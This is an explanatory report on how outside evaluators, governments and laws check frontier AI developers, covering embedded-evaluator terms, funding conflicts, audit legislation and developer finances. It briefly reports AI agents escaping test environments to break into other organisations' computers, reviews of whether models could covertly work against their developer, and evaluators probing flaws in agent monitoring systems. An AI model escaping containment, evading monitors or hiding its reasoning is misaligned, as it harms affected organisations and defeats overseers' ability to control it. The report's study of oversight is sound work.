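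In *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Liu (2026) quoted the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, as saying that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined to appear. Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage that their agents cause. That would give companies a reason to prevent incidents, but it might also make them slower to look for ones that nobody else has noticed. Anthropic's fourth incident was seven months old when the company found it. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

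## Who decides what reviewers may publish, and who pays them?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that these evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The reviewers then had to negotiate what they could see and publish. The companies had most of the bargaining power, because a reviewer can do little without their permission.

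### The October negotiations

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

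The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The fear is reasonable because an embedded evaluator may learn how one company trains its models cheaply while colleagues work inside a competitor. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

However, a trade secret can also be evidence about risk. An important question in METR's first review of Anthropic was whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. To answer it, METR needed details of the training, which a company has good commercial reasons to keep secret. Even if the company cuts those details from a report in good faith, readers may be unable to judge the conclusion.

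Reuters saw a contract of a kind the companies already use, which can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential, so such a clause comes close to giving the company a veto over publication unless the contract defines "confidential" narrowly.

One of the sources said that by 8 October Anthropic had become more open with some evaluators. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not reflect all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

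OpenAI had used stricter terms that summer, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack its system for monitoring agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The researchers had no right to disclose those redactions on their own, so a reader could not tell whether anything was missing. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

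Reviewers may also hold back without a contract requiring it. When METR and Redwood wrote up the Hugging Face incident, they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Publication clauses can't prevent this kind of caution, and readers can't measure how much it affects a report.

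### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic published its terms on 15 October. It explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't make all its safety information public, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, Reuters reported. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. Those in the third have similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

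METR is the only organisation in the top tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The six do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

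Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that Anthropic has defined in advance. METR may then describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

These are good terms by the standards of 2025, when Anthropic gave outside testers about a week with a new model. Still, narrow categories can cover a lot of evidence, as Anthropic's heavy cuts to METR's November study showed. The ban on architecture could also matter, because monitors rely on models writing out their reasoning, and a new design might let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. METR has no right to see the design, though it might learn of such a change from training records or conversations with staff.

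SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Under its own published rules, SecureBio controls the methods, analysis and write-up of its public reports, and developers may only mark confidential business information for removal. These rules are compatible with Anthropic's because they don't cover whether a report is published, which Anthropic decides. An evaluator that refused to soften a finding could therefore end up with no public report.

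### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a defined task, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

Apollo's terms are the best known because Apollo published them and thezvi quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and write two public reports on whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether the company would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

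Apollo has to treat what employees tell it differently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish that only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule has some justification, since employees can be wrong or hold a grudge. But interviews are most useful for learning things that nobody recorded, which are the hardest to establish any other way.

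OpenAI also limits whom Apollo can talk to. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Such an employee therefore could not discuss a safety complaint in detail with an assessor unless the company knew beforehand. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

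The other three agreements are narrower or less clear. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). A second METR project, on monitoring, has no agreed scope yet. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

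Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, saw outside auditors haggling over small improvements in access, although the company's chief executive had promised more than that on 12 September. He asked colleagues why, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni is one of three safety researchers OpenAI recently fired, reportedly over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration. All three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation, and all three said the new terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They have a grievance, but they also know how the company dealt with its last outside reviewers. Whether or not the firings were right, they may make other employees more careful about what they tell Apollo.

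OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

METR published its own conditions on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. That month, more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter from evaluators calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

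| Terms | Access to information and staff | Who decides on publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | Approval covers the whole report |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information than the first tier | The evaluator | Anthropic can require them; the evaluator can challenge them publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Close to an employee's, without customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | METR | Narrow categories set in advance; METR can say whether they were justified |
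| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Selected models, data and records for four months; approved staff | Apollo, but OpenAI can ask for a delay | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |
| METR's proposed conditions | Private interviews with staff; openness about limits on access | The evaluator, in good time | The evaluator is open about them |

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in reviewers' access to people. Anthropic's top tier comes close to METR's conditions on this, but OpenAI's terms with Apollo do not. The companies are more alike on redaction, since both can remove evidence and the reviewer can tell readers in either case that something was removed.

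Much less is known about the other three developers. Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. The signatories pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). President Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding". It does not specify what the evaluator may see or publish, so a company could satisfy it with a private report.

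Google and Meta let METR test their internal models for the Frontier Risk Report but kept control over their non-public information. Google DeepMind has also worked on how an evaluator can keep its questions from the company it is testing. Three of its researchers wrote that in one such arrangement "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). That protects a test against cheating but gives the evaluator no right to publish the results. Elon Musk of SpaceX backed Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, but outsiders cannot learn the terms from a statement of support.

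### Who pays

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers.

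METR accepts significant amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies charge for the use of their models, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It could in principle buy tokens for publicly sold models, but it can't buy access to unreleased ones, so it would still depend on the companies even if it paid for all its tokens. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs an evaluation company, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

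AVERI, the think tank that promotes audits, also relies on donors, at least one of which would gain from the audit market AVERI argues for. This conflict of interest is milder because no AI company can punish AVERI by cancelling an audit.

Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and carry out alignment assessments. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two firms say that each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has reason to stay on good terms with the companies that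 make it.

Listed companies also pay their own auditors, and those audits can still be useful. But an accounting firm with 500 equal clients loses only 0.2% of its income if one leaves. An evaluator with five possible clients, all frontier developers, could lose a fifth or more, and one that works only for Anthropic could lose everything. Pooling the money would weaken the pressure to please clients. If the five companies paid into a common fund and someone else used it to appoint reviewers, no single company could cut off a reviewer that displeased it.

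Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own reviewers. This can skew the findings even if every reviewer is honest, because experts differ in how much evidence they want before they call a risk low. A company that knows reviewers' past work can pick a lenient one without asking for changes to the review.

Personal ties can also bias reviewers. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would ordinarily have a conflict of interest, and that by this standard METR might have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic.

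Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and worries a great deal about AI. Friendship with an AI company's staff could make a reviewer lenient, while a prior belief that AI is dangerous could make one alarmist. METR has agreed with every risk rating Anthropic has given but sharply criticised the arguments for several of them, so its record doesn't clearly fit either suspicion. This is somewhat reassuring, but it can't settle the matter because the same people form the judgements and choose how to word them.

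### Six people in a large company

Capacity may be a bigger problem than bias. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for its September account of its agents' break-ins. At one minute per transcript, six people working 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 670 years to read them all. The team has to sample, or use AI agents to read for it, as the Hugging Face investigators did. Ryan Greenblatt, one of those investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

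METR's website lists 27 technical staff, and it would need 30 to place six people in each of the five frontier developers. It could share people between companies, but the companies discussed banning that to protect their secrets. A ban would be hardest on small evaluators, which make up most of the field.

METR recruits from the same pool of people as the AI companies. It promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, but as a nonprofit it has no shares to offer. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, so an Anthropic engineer who wanted to leave and evaluate the company would have to sell their shares first.

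Money has become less of a constraint. In August METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. At a guessed cost of $700,000 a year per researcher, including computing, that would pay for about 20 more researchers for five years. The $71 million is less than a tenth of what Anthropic expects to spend on evaluation capacity over a similar period. If most of the new jobs are at firms that developers pay, METR's independent funding will cover a shrinking share of the field.

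Reviewers become more attractive to thieves as they learn more, and the companies' worry about secrecy is strongest here. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. *How we protect confidential information* (2026), which METR published before it disclosed the incidents, describes automated alerts, outside security advisers and security tests at least once a year. A state-backed attacker could still find a nonprofit an easier target than OpenAI. Having reviewers use company devices that stay on company premises reduces that risk, but it also lets the company see what they are looking at.

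### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared METR to the resident examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks. Amodei had used the same precedent in September. Gyges thinks the comparison is so misleading that it looks like an attempt to evade real oversight, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

Gyges is right about authority. A bank examiner works for the government. The law requires the bank to open its records, the regulator can order changes or impose penalties, and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave. METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, and if it finds a serious danger, it can publish its findings but must rely on others to act.

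Another weakness is the small number of reviewers. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Krell added that large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. In Krell's experience of security audits, two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, and the rest goes unexamined.

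METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic, whereas American bank regulators keep most of their findings about individual banks confidential. Publicity also gives METR some protection from dismissal. Anthropic announced the arrangement prominently, so it would be embarrassed to end it after a bad report, and its new shareholders would ask why. That protection depends on outsiders being able to see that a reviewer has been dismissed. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce are for fixed periods, so it could drop an awkward reviewer by not renewing, and outsiders would have trouble telling that from an ordinary end to the work.

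People who welcome the arrangements mostly accept these points. Krell called METR's access a real step and would rather have it than not. John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, called it the best news of the week and hoped it would become standard. Thezvi was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily brought in credible partners, but insisted in the same post that it had not kept its chief executive's promise.

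Their best argument is that METR's staff can learn at Anthropic what records a reviewer needs, which questions employees can answer and which redactions hinder a review. No regulator currently has examiners who know how to do this work, and lawmakers who want mandatory audits will need that knowledge. The terms of review have also improved quickly. In 2023 METR had no right to publish its findings on GPT-4, and by late 2026 it could publish a risk assessment that Anthropic disliked.

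Voluntary access could become a reason not to legislate. Some critics quoted by Tom's Hardware want state regulation instead and see the same conflicts of interest that have troubled accounting. Recent events partly support them, because the companies made their largest concessions under heavy public pressure after the Hugging Face break-in, and such pressure fades. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, with more models and information on how test results affect release decisions. Its terms will be an early sign of whether access keeps widening after public attention fades.

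## What do governments test, and what does the law require?

METR and Apollo Research can see only what the companies agree to show them. Government testers in Britain and the United States also need the companies' consent. Only the European Union can force a developer to give officials access to a model.

### Britain's testers

The UK AI Security Institute looks for dangerous abilities in models, tries to break their safeguards, and suggests fixes to the developer, often before release. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer, Britain's AI minister said it had tested more than 30 models by April (Narayan, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but notes that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

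The institute publishes some of its findings. In May it reported that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, according to Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). That is roughly fivefold growth a year, and recent models were well ahead of the trend. Outsiders can use such a figure to judge the industry's claims about its progress, but not whether one company's safeguards work.

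The weakness of a voluntary arrangement became clear in September 2026, when the institute said in a published letter that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had access to Claude Mythos 5.1. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US officials had reviewed them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to Kelly's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, though the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list the others. For some weeks a foreign government may have decided which models British officials could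 examine, and Britain had no law it could use to compel access.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee proposes a separate regulator that could require independent verification of safety claims, pause risky training and delay a release. The institute would supply evidence and the regulator would enforce. That division seems sensible, because engineers may talk less freely to a tester who can also punish their employer.

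The government's own plans are smaller. In October it said it would amend a cybersecurity bill to deal with serious AI incidents, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from 1 December, proposes an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risk, but for now it only asks the companies to cooperate.

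### Secret tests in the United States

The US counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until this autumn. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In April the administration pushed out its director after four days over ties to Anthropic, and the next director resigned after three months, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

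The centre used to publish assessments of named models. In June, administration officials told it to stop, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, and as of November it had not resumed. It still issues guidance and helps build tests. One of these tests, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The centre's partner, Scale AI, tried it on about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised a question as possibly dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

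Other agencies now have a larger role. In June Trump signed an order under which companies may give the government their strongest models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The National Security Agency and two civilian agencies build a classified benchmark used to decide which models the scheme covers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

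The administration finished the testing framework by early August but has kept it confidential. Neither officials nor companies have to release results or say which companies took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A nonprofit sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but officials later declined to produce the important ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

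It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because a published test for hacking ability could teach hackers something, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. Neither reason justifies withholding the list of models tested or a one-line verdict on each. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and that the process was "productive". Because the government has published nothing, outsiders have only OpenAI's word for how the review went.

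### Disclosure and audit in the law

A disclosure law requires a company to publish statements about itself, and an audit law also requires it to pay someone independent to check them. Of the rules in force or on the way, only Illinois's requires an audit, though Europe's code of practice calls for outside evaluation.

| Rule | When it applies | What the developer must disclose | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
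| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Safety framework; a report with each new model; serious incidents within 15 days | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Safety framework; serious incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Partly from 2027; main duties from 2028 | Safety framework; a report with each new model; serious incidents within 72 hours | Annual independent audit |
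| EU AI Act and code of practice | Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 | Safety framework and risk reports to the Commission; some summaries to the public | External evaluation, with exceptions |

The three state laws cover the same few companies. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only a few models exceed that computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

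California's SB 53 requires slightly more than self-description. A developer must follow the framework it publishes and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must also state how far outside evaluators took part in assessing that risk, but it can comply by stating that none did. The state attorney general can sue over false statements, but the law provides for no inspections to find them and relies instead on incident reports and whistleblowers.

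### How California dropped its audits

California has twice come close to requiring audits. Under SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, any developer of a model that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The auditor would have seen unredacted records, listed any breaches of the bill's safety rules and assessed the company's internal controls. The developer would have published a redacted version of the audit report, and the attorney general could have asked for the full one. A state agency would have written binding rules for the auditors, which AI auditing still lacks.

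Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected to regulating only the largest and most expensive models, since small specialised ones might be as dangerous, and warned that this could create a false sense of security. He did not single out the audits.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in 2025. A July draft would have required annual independent audits starting in 2030, giving a new auditing profession more than four years to form. Legislators removed the audits in September, shortly before they passed the bill, but kept the requirement that companies disclose how far outside evaluators took part.

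### What Illinois will audit

Illinois revived the idea of mandatory independent audits, with an earlier start date. Under SB 315, large developers must hire an independent third party to audit them each year from 2028. The House passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026.

The audit covers compliance with the developer's own safety framework, though the law prescribes the topics the framework must address. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), a framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, protects unreleased weights, uses independent third parties to evaluate dangers, and handles the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. An auditor can check that the company followed its framework on each topic, but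 not that it set the right thresholds.

A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes material updates within 30 days. Anthropic altered its early-warning threshold for automated research between two risk reports in 2026. After such a change, an Illinois auditor would presumably test the company against whichever version applied at the time, so a developer could loosen a rule and still pass.

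Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, said that both small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Late amendments clarified what qualifications an auditor needs. An accounting firm is good at checking whether a committee met and whether a required test took place before a launch, while a specialist such as METR is better placed to notice that the test was too easy. Because the law asks about compliance, accounting firms may win most of the work, and a weak test that took place on schedule could pass the audit.

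Legal summaries disagree about who will see the full report. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), the public gets a redacted summary, while the state's emergency management agency and attorney general get the full report. Hunton describes the state's copy as summarised and redacted too. If National Law Review is right, state officials can compare the two versions to see whether a company has redacted something embarrassing as a trade secret, but under Hunton's reading they will know little more than the public.

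Startups objected to the cost. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network called audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). But a startup with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't need one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs up to $600,000, about 0.12% of revenue for the smallest company that needs one.

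TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, had a better objection. Its representative told legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. SB 1047's rules for auditors might have filled this gap. Auditing companies against their own frameworks is less subjective, but that is because it leaves out the hardest judgements.

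Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation. Its reporting duties may also be hard to apply. A company must report a model if, "outside a controlled test", the model deceives the company to evade oversight and the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The agents that reached other organisations' computers in 2026 were being tested at the time, and it isn't obvious that a test is still controlled once the agent has left the test environment.

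### What Europe asks for

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require them to use outside evaluators, but the code of practice, which the Commission received in July 2025 from experts it had appointed, asks for them. Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show this some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

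Signatories to the code agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model's systemic risks in addition to their own tests. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and find nobody qualified. Because there are so few evaluators and most are busy, the second exemption could cover many releases. After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, including ones with few safeguards, so that research can continue.

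The evaluators test a model and sign no opinion on the company, so none of this is an audit. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Under the Act, it can appoint independent experts to do the testing and can demand access for them. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million, 200 times Illinois's maximum for one violation.

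The Commission's response to the agent break-ins may become the first serious use of these powers. By mid-October 2026 it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

Some lawyers argue that the law doesn't apply to such tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but this exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". Although the agents entered the systems of real organisations, the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. This suggests a deliberate trial, so an escape from a test that was supposed to be sealed fits the definition poorly.

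The case for the exemption looks strong for a model not yet on sale and weak for one already on the market. The Commission could also avoid that dispute by examining the company's commercial models, which the Act clearly covers, because a company whose test environments leak may have poor security and risk assessment for those models too. Both companies also signed the code, which calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including before release.

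### The White House accord

The White House chose a voluntary accord, dated 29 September 2026, that creates no legal duty. It describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories agreed that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

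The third layer resembles an accountant's tests of internal controls. It checks whether the controls work, which is a narrower question than whether the models are safe.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the six signatories. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They set no deadline for an auditor to finish. By 31 January they also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

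Under those deadlines, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to apply, even though the criteria come first under the international assurance standard. Anthropic and OpenAI can probably cite the evaluators they already have, so the December deadline is harder for Google, Meta and SpaceX, which have announced much less. The administration has not said how it will check compliance.

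### Should evaluators need a licence?

Congress could replace these arrangements with one federal law. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already under consideration, according to The Next Web. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would override some state laws, though Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. If a federal law displaced Illinois's audit duty before 2028, the duty would end before any developer had faced a state audit.

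The case for licensing evaluators comes from accounting, where a regulator can bar careless auditors from practising. Anthropic chooses its own evaluators, sometimes pays them, and has an interest in continuing to choose them.

A licensing body would have to examine candidates on methods that are still unsettled. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that results become less accurate as systems become more complex.

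The other difficulty is who would grant the licence. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that Trump administration officials had long distrusted the best-qualified reviewers because of their ties to effective altruism, and that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". The same administration removed the head of its own testing centre over links to Anthropic. If it controlled the licences, it could exclude METR without disputing any of METR's findings. A licence would therefore protect the public only if the issuing body were independent of both the White House and the companies. The US audit regulator is a partial model, since it sits outside the executive departments, but the SEC appoints its board and can remove its members.

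## What is known about the profits of companies that publish no accounts of their own?

US rules on audited accounts exist mainly to protect people who buy shares on the open market. A company that sells its shares only to private investors does not have to publish its revenue, its profit or loss, or an auditor's opinion, though fraud law covers what it tells those investors.

The most important case is OpenAI, which told its shareholders in 2025 that it had made $4.3 billion in revenue and burned $2.5 billion in cash in the first half of the year. The public learned this only from reporters, in *OpenAI’s First Half Results* (Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, 2025). OpenAI had never released audited accounts to the public, according to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026).

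European countries require somewhat more. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary has to file accounts, and Deloitte gave those for 2024 a clean audit opinion. Because it counted as a small company, the subsidiary could publish just a balance sheet and notes. OpenAI Ireland's *Abridged Financial Statements* put its net assets at about €442,000. Its income comes from its American parent on "cost-plus" terms, so the parent covers its costs and adds a margin. If the subsidiary spent €10 million and the margin were 5%, it would make a profit of €500,000, even if the group were losing billions. The audited accounts therefore don't show whether OpenAI as a whole is profitable.

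### Developers inside larger groups

The audited accounts of Alphabet and Meta each cover the whole group, because accountants treat a parent and its subsidiaries as one company and cancel out sales between them. When Google uses its Gemini models in its search engine, no sale takes place, and any extra income counts as advertising revenue.

Listed groups in the US must also break their results into segments, but the segments follow how managers run the business. In their 2025 accounts, Alphabet reported Google Services, Google Cloud and a collection of smaller ventures, and Meta reported its apps and its headset business. Neither reported its AI developer separately. Even Alphabet's managers would have to decide how much search revenue to credit to Gemini before they could say whether it makes money.

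SpaceX reports AI as a segment, alongside rockets and satellite internet. It merged with xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, in February 2026. In May it filed an S-1, the registration statement a company must file before selling shares to the public. The filing disclosed SpaceX's finances for the first time, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The figures below come from that filing and from SpaceX's third-quarter results.

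| SpaceX's AI segment | Revenue | Operating result | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.62 billion | Loss of $1.56 billion | Not known |
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | Loss of $6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $0.82 billion | Loss of $2.5 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $7.6 billion | Profit, amount not known | $16.4 billion |

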